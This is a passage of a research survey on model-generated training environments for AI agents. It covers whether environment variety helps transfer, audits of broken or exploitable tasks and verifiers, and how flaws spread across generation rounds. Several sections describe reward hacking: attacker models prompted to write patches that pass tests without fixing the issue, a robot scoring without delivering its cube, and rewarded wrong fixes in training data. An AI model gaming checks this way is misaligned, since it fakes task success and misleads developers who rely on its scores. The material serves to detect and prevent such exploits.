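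A test of transfer should use tasks from a different source than the training tasks. OMNI-EPIC didn't test for transfer, and SIMA 2 trained in some Genie 3 worlds and was tested in others, so both sets of worlds came from the same source. A comparison agent should also get the same amount of compute, because almost any extra training might help.

A study can show that variety matters only if it compares many environments with few while keeping the amount of practice the same. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reported gains on outside benchmarks, but its comparison changed the simulator, not the number of environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding environments from adding tasks. A thousand errands in one simulated shop, for example, are many tasks in a single environment.

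Such tests can support three different claims:

- Training in varied environments helps an agent in new ones.
- It still helps when a model generates the environments.
- It helps more when a model of interestingness chooses them.

### Task spaces that people designed

The early evidence comes from simulated worlds in which a program varied the layout and the goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a 3D space of generated worlds and multiplayer games. Agents trained there in generations, with each generation learning partly by imitating the best agent from the previous one. They failed completely on only a small percentage of held-out tasks, which were also impossible for people. With a little further training, they could learn complex tasks unlike those they had practised.

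*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested its agent, AdA, on 30 hand-written tasks kept out of training, and human players attempted the same tasks. Both AdA and the players improved as they repeated a task, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast as the players did. More attempts raised AdA's score on over 80% of the tasks. Hand-written tasks are a more independent test than generated ones, but these still took place in the kind of world AdA had trained in.

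*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent on tens of millions of generated two-dimensional physics tasks, drawn from a space that includes walking robots, grasping and simple video games. After further training on particular tasks of interest, the agent did significantly better than one that started from scratch. The comparison doesn't count the earlier training, which could involve billions of simulated steps. That training is easier to justify if one agent serves as the starting point for many tasks.

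People designed all three spaces, and no model judged whether a task was interesting. The results therefore support variety in general.

*SimToolReal* (2026) applied the same approach to robot hands. A simulated hand learned to move simple generated objects into random positions, then had to copy human tool use with tools it had never handled. Its score on the tools rose along with its training reward. This is encouraging, but two measures that both improve during training will correlate even if the variety of objects contributes nothing. Comparing this hand with one trained on only a few objects would be a better test.

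### Training in a single environment

Language-model agents trained in one environment mostly improve in that environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 in each of five environments, including a web shop, a household game and a search engine. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment but by about 3 points on average in the other four.

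Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that training a model in one environment often made it worse in others. When they trained a Llama model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, its success rate on the puzzle rose by 36 points. But its success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in a web shop and from 25.8% to 20.5% in a household game.

Training on Sokoban, an abstract grid, preserved other skills better than training in the more realistic household game, so realism didn't explain which environments harmed other skills least. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the agent has to read at each step and how far ahead it has to plan. They call the evidence indicative because they compared only four environments.

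They then tested the first factor directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall. This raised scores in 11 of 15 comparisons on unfamiliar environments. The Sokoban agent's success in the web shop recovered to 24.8%, still well below its level before training.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), by contrast, attributes its agents' transfer partly to tasks that mirror real professional work, and warns that synthetic tasks may have artificial patterns that limit transfer. The two positions are compatible if realistic work happens to involve a lot of reading and planning. A generator could then produce tasks that require both without accurately imitating an office.

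### More environments with the same amount of practice

The clearest evidence that variety helps comes from environments built by hand. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 of them. Each is a program that generates endless problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They trained four models under the same conditions on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, where each collection included all the smaller ones. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none of the models had trained on.

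Every model did better when trained on a larger collection of environments. Even a single environment can supply unlimited problems, so the models trained on small collections lacked variety rather than data.

Zeng and colleagues tested models on 50 environments of their own and on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. Training a small model for about 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 environments raised its benchmark average by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from 3,600 more hours on its original training data. This comparison favours the environments, because the model had already stopped improving on the original data. In a fairer comparison, another model gained about 2 points more from the 400 environments than from the same training on 103,000 mathematics problems, though some of the benchmarks weren't mathematical.

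Zeng and colleagues wrote the environments themselves because, in early trials, they found it hard to keep the questions unambiguous, the problem generators reliable and the verifiers robust without human help.

### ReSyn's generated environments

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of environments. The system starts with about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "interval scheduling", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes eight Python environments for each. Every environment has a function that creates problems at a chosen difficulty, another that puts them into words, and a verifier.

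In one environment, the model has to cross a grid of numbers from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, with the smallest possible total. A sample grid is:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Always stepping to the smaller neighbour gives a total of 25. The best route goes down the left side and along the bottom, and totals 24. The verifier finds this total with a standard algorithm, so Claude never has to solve the puzzle by reasoning.

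Claude also reviews the code and the questions for faults, and may revise an environment that fails. The system then discards environments where problems labelled harder don't lower Claude's own success rate. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 survived, and they supplied about 16,000 training problems. He and colleagues used these to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
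|---|---|---|
| BBH, 23 kinds of reasoning task | 65.9 | 75.2 |
| BBEH, much harder versions of the same kinds | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| GSM8K, mathematics word problems | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.8 | 14.0 |

The 27% relative improvement that the paper reports on BBEH is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer to each kind of task would score 13.1. The AIME gain is little more than one extra problem out of 30. The improvements on BBH and GSM8K are substantial.

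BBH isn't a fully independent test, however, because He and colleagues got many of the keywords by showing Claude one problem from each BBH task and asking for related topics. These one- or two-word topics are unlikely to leak answers, but they steer the training towards the kinds of reasoning that BBH measures. The mathematics benchmarks weren't used to generate keywords. GSM8K problems and ReSyn problems had an average similarity of 0.36, on a scale where about 0.8 usually indicates the same underlying task.

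The paper also compares ReSyn with SynLogic, a model trained on 35 hand-made tasks, which scored 66.5 on BBH. He et al. copied that score from the SynLogic paper. They say that paper underestimated the original Qwen model's score because its scoring program missed some correct answers. SynLogic's score may be too low for the same reason, so ReSyn's 8.7-point lead doesn't show that generated environments beat hand-made ones.

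Their more useful experiment kept the number of problems at about 16,000 and changed how many environments supplied them:

| Environments | Problems from each | BBH score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than He and colleagues' claim that a large collection is crucial. Training on 25 environments produced more than half of the total gain over the untrained model, and going from 25 to 100 lowered the score. Some of the differences could be luck, because the environments were chosen at random and the paper reports only one result for each size. A larger collection is also more likely to include something close to each of BBH's 23 kinds of task, which would raise the score without making the model better at unfamiliar problems. Repeating the comparison on mathematics would help separate these explanations, but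 the paper reports it only for BBH.

### Generated variety for agents that use tools

ReSyn's models answer puzzles in a single reply. The largest experiment on agents that use software tools over many steps comes from Apple. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) built a generator with separate controls for the variety of tools, tasks and databases, then trained 849 models of four sizes. As the training data grew, adding new tools and databases became more effective than adding tasks, and making the data more complex brought larger gains. On four benchmarks, models trained according to these findings beat models trained on earlier generated data. With this many training runs, the results are much less likely to be due to luck than those from ReSyn's three runs.

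Smaller studies mostly point the same way, with weaker support:

- *Terminal-Universe* (2026) started with 17,558 command-line environments and doubled the training data in different ways. New environments raised the score from 53.2 to 56.0, while a second task or a second solution for each existing one raised it only to about 54. The gap of roughly 2 points is smaller than the reported spread of every score, which ranges from 2.4 to 4.1.
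- *DIVE* (2026) found that widening the range of tools from one subject area to four, with 12,000 training examples, helped more on unfamiliar tools than increasing the examples from 12,000 to 48,000. But the larger sets contained only web research tasks, so the kind of task changed along with the variety.
- In *ToolSpace* (2026), scores rose overall as the share of environments used went from one-sixteenth to all of them, but with ups and downs along the way. A banking benchmark that needs a narrow set of tools improved more slowly.
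- *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns, because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. The first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so this pattern could appear even if every environment were equally useful.

*NexForge* (2026) comes closest to a null result. It replaced the varied scenarios behind 2,000 command-line tasks with a neutral one, and the trained model remained competitive. The paper still predicts that scenarios will matter in larger collections, where repeating neutral ones would make the tasks generic. The types of task still varied, so the result suggests that varying the scenarios around similar work adds little at this scale.

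Scores can also rise because the test is too similar to the training data. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) reports steady improvement as the number of generated app environments grew from 240 to 969. The 149 test environments were also generated, from the instructions in the evaluation set, so an agent could do well on them by learning how this generator builds apps.

These results, mainly the Apple experiment, are moderate evidence that generated variety helps. They do not show that generated environments are as good as the same number of hand-built ones.

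### Broader skill or practice with the format?

A model can score higher after training because it has learned to present answers properly or to call tools in the expected way. These abilities are useful but much narrower than reasoning or planning.

*Agent World Model* shows how hard it is to separate ability from familiarity with an interface. Its agents trained in 526 generated environments and reached every tool through the same two commands, one to list the tools and one to use them. A malformed command ended the attempt with a penalty. The researchers then converted three outside benchmarks to the same two commands, intending to measure ability instead of familiarity with each benchmark's format. But this also gave their agents an interface they had practised in tens of thousands of attempts, while the untrained model had no such practice.

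The gains on BFCLv3, a tool-calling benchmark, fit this concern. The 8-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 53.8 to 65.9, but it gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few calls and only 1.1 points on those that need the most. Its score for avoiding calls to unsuitable tools fell from 76.4 to 70.8, probably because the penalty discouraged it from declining to act.

Other results from *Agent World Model* are harder to attribute to format. On τ²-bench, where agents handle customer requests for airlines, shops and phone companies, the same model gained 4.5 points even on the hardest tasks. A control model that practised the same tasks with the same tools, but with replies simulated by GPT-5, scored slightly below the untrained model on BFCLv3. Training in only 10 environments severely reduced performance. So practising the format in a few environments wasn't sufficient, and neither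 was practising with simulated replies.

ReSyn started from a model that could already follow instructions, and it corrected the scoring of BBH so that minor differences in wording no longer counted as errors. It also tested the models with worked examples, which show what a good answer looks like. The original model scored 65.9 with no examples and 70.4 with three, while ReSyn's model did best with none, at 75.2. The gap between the models is therefore 9.3 points without examples and 4.8 when each has its better setting. The original model could get about half of the 9.3-point gain from three examples.

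*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) tests whether practice with tools helps models when the tools are removed. The researchers trained models to solve problems inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer with files and programs. The models also got better at answering without the sandbox, and on most tasks they outperformed models trained without it. Knowing how to operate the sandbox can't directly explain this improvement. The experiment shows that agent practice can carry over, but it doesn't vary the number of environments, so it doesn't show that generated variety is the cause.

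Habits learned in one environment can also hurt performance in another. BabyAI gives the agent a list of available actions at every step. After training there, the larger of Xi and colleagues' models dropped from 28.6 to 10.3 in the web shop because it had come to depend on the list. Generated environments that share one convenient interface could encourage the same dependence, even if their subjects vary widely.

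### Does a judge of interestingness improve transfer?

Systems built around a model's judgments of interestingness provide almost no evidence about whether skills carry over to new tasks. OMNI was never tested outside its own set of tasks, and AC/DC's comparisons don't isolate the effect of the judge. ReSyn also uses a model as a judge, but only to decide whether an environment is sound and suitably demanding, so a dull environment could still pass.

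*Envs-FORGE* (2026) shows that the choice of environments can matter even when their number is fixed. Its method and several fixed recipes each produced 100 verified environments for training. On three benchmarks of command-line and software work, the method beat the best recipe by 1.3 to 2.4 points and the untrained model by 3.7 to 9.2 points, so a fixed recipe provided most of the benefit. The comparison didn't test interestingness, so it shows only that a better judge might improve results.

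A direct test would have one generator produce a large pool of working environments of similar difficulty. One model would train on those the judge rates most interesting, another on a random selection of the same size, and a third on a selection of that size made with a simple measure of text similarity. All three would then attempt tasks written by people who had not seen the pool. The similarity measure matters because it matched GPT-3 in OMNI's simplest test. If it matched the judge here too, the benefit would come from removing near-duplicates rather than from the judge's ratings of what is worthwhile.

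## How often are training environments flawed?

Audits published in 2026 found serious flaws in many of the environments and benchmarks they checked, whether people or models had built them. There are three kinds of flaw, and they affect an agent's pass rate differently:

| Flaw | Effect on the pass rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task can't be done | Usually zero | An online shop has no working checkout |
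| The verifier rejects correct work | Too low | A test requires a function name that the instructions never mention |
| The verifier rewards wrong work | Too high | A delivery robot passes without its package |

The first two flaws are hard to tell apart from scores alone, because in both cases good attempts fail. An agreement rate, such as the 72.7% for OMNI-EPIC's success checks, doesn't show whether a verifier is mostly too strict or too lenient.

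One success proves that a task can be done, and one accepted wrong answer proves that a verifier is exploitable. Failed attempts are weaker evidence, because a better agent might have finished the task and a better attacker might have fooled the verifier. Counts of impossible tasks can therefore be too high, and counts of exploitable tasks are usually too low.

### Websites that look finished

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, used language models to generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services. Each had 15 to 30 pages and its own database, and together they offered 6,842 tasks. The websites averaged 12.4 defects each, 4.9 of which blocked a task. A program searched for a way to complete each task within a limited number of steps, and found one for only 48.6% of tasks.

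One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The pages looked plausible, but the mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart, and no link led to the cart. Even an agent that got past these problems would have failed, because no button recorded the order as placed.

The researchers' system repairs such sites before training starts. Ordinary programs check links and data, while four checkers based on GPT-4 look at page structure, content, consistency between pages and whether tasks can be completed. The system then fixes the defects, starting with those that cause others, and rechecks the affected parts. This takes about 18 minutes per site.

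| Checking and repair | Defects per site | Tasks that can be completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 48.6% |
| Fixed rules only | 9.8 | 53.2% |
| One GPT-4 checker | 6.2 | 70.4% |
| Full system | 3.3 | 94.8% |

The 94.8% figure could be too high, because the repair process used the same kind of search that produced it. A separately written search program found 92.9% of tasks possible, and the researchers' replay of a sample gave 91.7%. The improvement is therefore real, though perhaps one task in twelve still can't be done. These figures don't measure how many tasks are exploitable, because a task counts as possible if any sequence of actions satisfies its completion check, even if the check accepts the wrong thing.

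To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to choose actions on the generated sites and then tested it on three outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Raw sites | Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | Repaired sites, reward for progress too |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (subset) | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

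On WebShop and MiniWoB++, more than half of the total gain appeared before the researchers added the reward for progress. On WebArena, the first gain of 2.3 points is within the margin of error. Repair also made it possible to calculate progress rewards reliably, so the contributions of repair and progress rewards aren't fully separate.

If a button is missing, an agent can do everything right up to that point and still get no reward for finishing, so training may discourage the right actions. The researchers tested the effect of each type of defect by putting them back into repaired sites one type at a time. Content errors, such as placeholder text, were the most common defects in the raw sites but often did little harm. Missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms were rarer but lowered success the most. The share of tasks that can be completed is therefore a better measure of a site's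 quality than its number of defects.

The 48.6% figure is for websites that a model generated without testing them. VeriEnv tests and fixes its copied sites before agents train on them. A system that skipped such checks could spend about half its training on impossible tasks.

### Software tests that accept wrong fixes

An auditor can check software tasks more strictly by running a suspect fix alongside a correct one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that people had screened for quality. In each task, the agent receives an issue, which describes a problem in a real open-source project, and has to change the code to solve it. Tests decide whether the change passes, and the project's own fix serves as a reference.

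The audit, first published in June 2026 and revised in November, covers 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Rajan gave an attacker model the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, then asked for up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Some of the successful patches worked only for the exact examples in the tests.

Rajan had another model write scripts that called the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs, then ran them on both the patch and the reference fix. Rajan counted a task as exploitable if a patch passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference fix on any of these inputs.

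| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable, counting only inputs described in the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests and the prompt were the same for the first two attackers, so the rise from 22.4% to 57.8% comes from the attacker alone. The Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages of three runs, in which the model exploited 35 of the 49 tasks at least once. It never passed the tests on ten of the other 14, so those ten may be sound or may just have been too hard for it.

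The last column gives a stricter measure. A patch that differs from the reference only on an unusual input may be a valid alternative, but a difference on an input the issue describes is more likely to be a real error. The last row is the closest to ordinary training, because an agent doesn't normally see the reference fix. The match is still imperfect, because the attacker could see the tests, which agents usually can't, but had far fewer attempts than an agent gets in training.

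Comparing patches with the reference also removed false alarms. In three of the 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 appeared to exploit, it had passed by submitting the correct fix. Rajan's June version counted these as exploits and reported a rate of 28.6%. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the reference, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference fix, possibly because solving the problem is the easiest way to pass the tests when the bug is small.

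### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows how a task can be exploited, but agents that aren't told to cheat may rarely exploit it. Rajan therefore also checked solutions that developers had used to train two coding models. Every solution had passed its task's tests, so each had in effect earned a reward.

The two sets get their bugs and fixes from different sources. In SWE-smith, a machine inserts a bug into working software, and the reference fix reverses it. In R2E-Gym, the reference fix is a commit, meaning a change that the project's developers made.

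| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Projects sampled | 12 | 5 |
| Solutions compared with the reference | 873 | 485 |
| Different on an input described in the issue | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Judged to be wrong fixes | 6.9% | 5.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 judged which differences were real errors and which were harmless, such as a change in formatting. No person labelled any of the cases. A second model's review gave similar results for R2E-Gym, but the two reviews disagreed more about SWE-smith, where 6.4% of solutions were marked wrong in both reviews and 10.5% in at least one.

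These rates are far below the 57.8% that Sonnet 5.5 achieved when told to cheat, but around one in 15 of the sampled solutions still taught the model a wrong fix.

The difference between 6.9% and 5.4% is not a reliable measure of how machine-made tasks compare with human-made ones. The 1.5-point gap is small enough to be chance. The projects also differ and weren't chosen at random, and the rates depend on how well the agents behaved as well as on the quality of the tests. Both rates exclude solutions identical to the reference fix, which were about twice as common in R2E-Gym.

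The reference fixes also differ. Reversing a small inserted bug leaves little room for interpretation, whereas a real commit may add a feature that programmers could build in many ways, along with unrelated changes. More of R2E-Gym's solutions therefore differed from the reference only in ways unrelated to the issue (59% versus 41%). R2E-Gym isn't purely human work either, since its paper describes the environments as procedural.

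Tasks with model-written issues and tasks from real projects tend to have different flaws. In 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases, the agent had followed the model-written issue more closely than the reference fix did, so the task's instructions and its official answer disagreed. Rajan found that 9 of 384 rewarded solutions (2.3%) were wrong in Open-SWE-Traces, an NVIDIA set whose tasks come from real projects. In two of these cases, the developers had bundled unrelated work into the same change and the tests checked only that work, so a solution that ignored the issue could pass.

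### Terminal tasks, and repairs that go wrong

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, tried to pass each task by a shortcut without seeing the verifier's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A model judged whether each passing attempt was a shortcut or a legitimate solution. People checked the first 49 exploitable tasks and found no mistakes.

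Of the 409 tasks, 238 came from SETA, an automatically generated collection, and 171 from the Terminal-Bench family. The audit doesn't give the total number of tasks from each source, so SETA's higher count may only mean that it supplied more tasks, not that its tasks are worse. The audit gives a separate rate only for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used test of leading models. The attackers exploited 47 of its 89 tasks, or 53%, well above the overall rate.

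The same paper describes an automatic repair system in which one model looks for exploits and another changes the environment to block them, over up to 15 rounds. A stricter verifier may also reject honest work. On 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 93.1% of honest attempts before the repairs. It succeeded in 91.2% after repairs that the system had checked against known correct solutions and fresh honest attempts, but in only 71.2% when all checks on repairs were switched off. The unchecked repairs did block slightly more attacks, so a developer who looked only at attacks would have preferred them.

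Rajan ran into the same problem with SWE-bench Verified. A model wrote new tests to block the exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Adding those tests would have made the tasks reject correct work. Asking a model to judge the repairs didn't help much. In one trial, the judge rated 7 of 8 tasks as fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one.

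Model-written repairs can work if a program runs each one before anyone relies on it. Rajan later found 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's training data. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that the reference fix passes and the wrong fix fails.

### Flaws that appear during training

Audits before training miss some flaws. General Reasoning audited its environments before it trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model that works in teams of agents. It kept checking them every one to three days during training by searching tens of thousands of recorded sessions for suspicious behaviour and scores. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code. Agents' behaviour in training revealed many kinds of flaw before any code review did.

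The paper counts how many repositories needed each kind of fix. These are some of the largest groups, and one repository can appear in several:

| Problem | Repositories |
|---|---|
| The agent could see answers, scoring criteria or the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Technical failures ended attempts early | 49 |
| The scoring was faulty or the task was broken | 34 |
| Always giving the same answer earned much of the score | 16 |

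The first and last problems reward wrong work, while the third can involve any of the three flaws. Technical failures have an effect similar to rejecting correct work, because a good attempt counts as a bad one if the environment crashes and returns a score of zero. Zarov and colleagues add that these false zeros depend partly on what the agent was doing, so they bias training as well as making it noisier.

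The figure of 114 includes repairs of every size, so it doesn't show that 114 of the 147 environments the model trained in were seriously flawed. For example, 48 repositories needed only a newer version of some shared software to stop agents from submitting an answer twice. The report also doesn't separate environments built by people from those built by models. It does show that widely used collections can contain basic errors, such as problems in R2E-Gym with no text.

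### Flaws in human-built benchmarks

OpenAI's audits of two software benchmarks provide a baseline for human work, because both benchmarks come from code that people wrote for real projects. Rajan reports that OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The benchmark's maintainers later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks (66%), which took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes for each task they changed. This percentage may be higher than OpenAI's estimate because the maintainers also fixed smaller problems.

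OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, the opposite of the error Rajan examined. OpenAI had chosen these tasks because models often failed them, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 138 tasks make up about 28% of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its tasks have this flaw. Rajan's results suggest that many other tasks have tests that accept wrong solutions, even though people had screened the benchmark.

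Careful repair doesn't remove every flaw. Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro and three other benchmarks released in 2026, usually with one attempt per task that could see the tests and one that couldn't:

| Benchmark | Exploitable tasks |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2 of 62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 1 of 67 |

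The attacker and the rule for counting exploits are the same here, so the differences come from the benchmarks. Some of these differences may reflect the type of task rather than how carefully people built it. The low rate for Terminal-Bench 4.1 isn't comparable to the 53% for version 2.0, because the version 2.0 audit used three attackers and a different standard of proof.

A verifier that resists attack can still be too lenient. Rajan corrupted correct outputs for 40 of the science tasks, for instance by adding noise or replacing values. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong outputs, even though no attacker had exploited any of those five tasks.

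### Are machine-generated environments worse?

These audits don't show that environments built by models have more flaws than those built by people. The highest rate of impossible tasks, about 51%, comes from generated websites that nobody had tested, while the human-built benchmarks were finished products. A fairer comparison would be with people's first drafts, which none of the audits examined.

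The audits also don't show that generated environments are as good. After repair, 5% to 8% of the website tasks were impossible, while OpenAI considered 30% of SWE-bench Pro broken. The two figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI looked for more kinds of fault and nobody attacked the repaired websites to see whether their verifiers would accept wrong work. SWE-smith and R2E-Gym are the closest to a direct comparison, but the difference between them is small and has several possible causes.

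The evidence is clearer on the value of testing. Checking and repair nearly doubled the share of website tasks that could be completed, and running tests exposed false exploits and faulty repairs that models had approved. Tasks written by people need such tests too, since even benchmarks that people had screened contained many flawed tasks. Each test finds only the kind of flaw it is designed to detect, so a generator that confirms its tasks can be solved, as many do, still needs to check whether its verifiers accept other correct solutions and reject wrong ones.

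## Do flaws accumulate as generation continues?

Flaws can accumulate in principle, because a generator that builds on its past tasks may copy their flaws, and exploitable tasks may be more likely than sound ones to enter the archive. Studies of systems trained repeatedly on data they generated themselves have found that quality falls in some and stays stable or rises in others.

### Why exploitable tasks may spread

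In OMNI-EPIC's cube-delivery task, a robot can pass by driving into the delivery zone without the cube. This shortcut is easy, so the success rate rises during training and the task looks learnable. A judge that compares it with earlier tasks may also rate it as new. The system then stores the task as learned and later gives it to the generator as an example to build on. The next task might add a second cube but keep the same faulty distance check.

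A sound version of the task is harder, so the robot is less likely to learn it in the time allowed, and selection favours the flawed version. Selection works against tasks that are impossible or reject correct work, because the agent fails them and the system discards them or files them as failures.

The advantage may not last. Once an agent uses the exploit on every attempt, its pass rate is 100% and *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so a system that picks parents by that score will stop choosing the task. But Faldor and colleagues' system picks the starting point for each proposal at random from the archive, so a task can still influence new ones after the agent has mastered its exploit.

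### An illustration with invented numbers

Assume the following:

- 10% of fresh proposals are exploitable.
- The system stores an exploitable task with probability 0.9 and a sound one with probability 0.3.
- Parents come from the latest generation of stored tasks.
- A child of an exploitable parent inherits the flaw half the time, and otherwise has the same 10% chance of being exploitable as a fresh proposal.

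Of the first 1,000 proposals, 100 are exploitable and the system stores 90 of them. It stores 270 of the 900 sound ones, so 25% of the stored tasks are exploitable. If a share *s* of these tasks is exploitable, the exploitable share of the next proposals is

*q* = 0.1 + 0.45*s*,

and the exploitable share of the next stored generation is

0.9*q* / (0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*)).

The table compares this case with three variations. "Inheritance only" means the system stores sound and exploitable tasks equally often. The check in the last column removes four in five exploitable tasks before storage.

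| Generation | Selection and inheritance | Selection only | Inheritance only | Both, with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 15% | 8% |
| 3 | 56% | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| 4 | 62% | 25% | 17% | 9% |
| Long run | 67% | 25% | 18% | 9% |

Neither selection nor inheritance alone raises the share of exploitable tasks above 25%. They reinforce each other because selection puts more exploitable tasks among the parents, and inheritance then puts more among the proposals.

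The check is so effective because exploitable tasks are now less likely to be stored than sound ones (18% versus 30%). If the check caught only half of the exploitable tasks, they would have a 45% chance of being stored, and their share would settle at 33%.

### R-Zero's answers become less accurate

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, measured the quality of self-generated tasks over several rounds. Their system writes mathematics questions and has no outside verifier. It starts with two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three steps:

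1. The Challenger learns to write questions that divide the Solver. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If *p̂* is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|*p̂* − ½|, which is highest when half of them match. It loses reward for questions worded much like others in the same batch.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those where between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers match the official one.
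3. The Solver trains on these questions and earns a reward of 1 whenever it gives the official answer.

The filter discards a question as too easy when one answer wins nine votes out of ten, even though that answer is more likely to be right than one that wins five. It also discards questions with very little agreement, which are often ambiguous.

Three rounds raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 42.6 to about 49.1. Over the same rounds, the share of official answers that were correct fell from 79% to 69% to 63%, according to Huang and colleagues, who checked 200 questions from each round against GPT-4o's answers. The questions also seem to have become harder, since the first-round Solver got 59% of the first set right and 47% of the third.

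A separate analysis used Gemini as the checker and continued for a fourth round:

| Round | Official answers judged correct | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 |

Measured accuracy falls by a large amount in both analyses, although the accuracy levels differ between them. Some of the apparent decline could come from the checkers' mistakes on harder questions.

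Wrong answers don't fully explain the drop in the Solver's score. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round 3, when about half of the official answers were wrong, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in round 1, when 29% were wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce diversity or amplify a model's biases.

*R-Diverse* (2026) supports the diversity explanation. In its tests, R-Zero's score fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, roughly where Huang and colleagues' model had started. A version that penalised questions that repeated earlier ones, or tested the same skill in different words, improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6.

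Answer quality has also declined in a system other than R-Zero. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes a system that generates questions about images and filters them by consensus. The accuracy of its training questions fell from 68.5% to 43.6%, and its results on four benchmarks all peaked by the sixth of eight rounds.

These experiments show that quality can decline over repeated rounds, but they don't show that flaws pass from earlier questions to later ones. R-Zero's Challenger doesn't derive new questions from stored ones. A simpler explanation for the falling accuracy is that the questions became too hard for the Solver to answer correctly.

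### Checking tasks by running them

A program can supply the official answer instead, as in Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Survive or Collapse* to test whether the choice of training tasks matters more than how the system rewards answers. A model wrote Python programs and learned to predict their output. An entry check admitted a program to training only if it ran successfully twice with the same output, but when the check was off, any program in a readable format could enter.

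The researchers also compared two rewards for the solver, one based on whether its answer matched the program's actual output and the other on how many of its 16 answers agreed, whether or not they were right. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language where every accepted program has exactly one answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Entry check | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
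|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Actual output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Actual output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Every Python run collapsed without the check, even when the reward used the actual output. The model had begun writing programs whose output varied between runs or depended on how Python displays decimals, so it no longer learned much from the reward. When the reward was agreement, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer almost every time. Ambiguous programs then earned more reward than sound ones, because agreement was easiest to reach on them. As in the selection argument, the flawed tasks looked the most successful.

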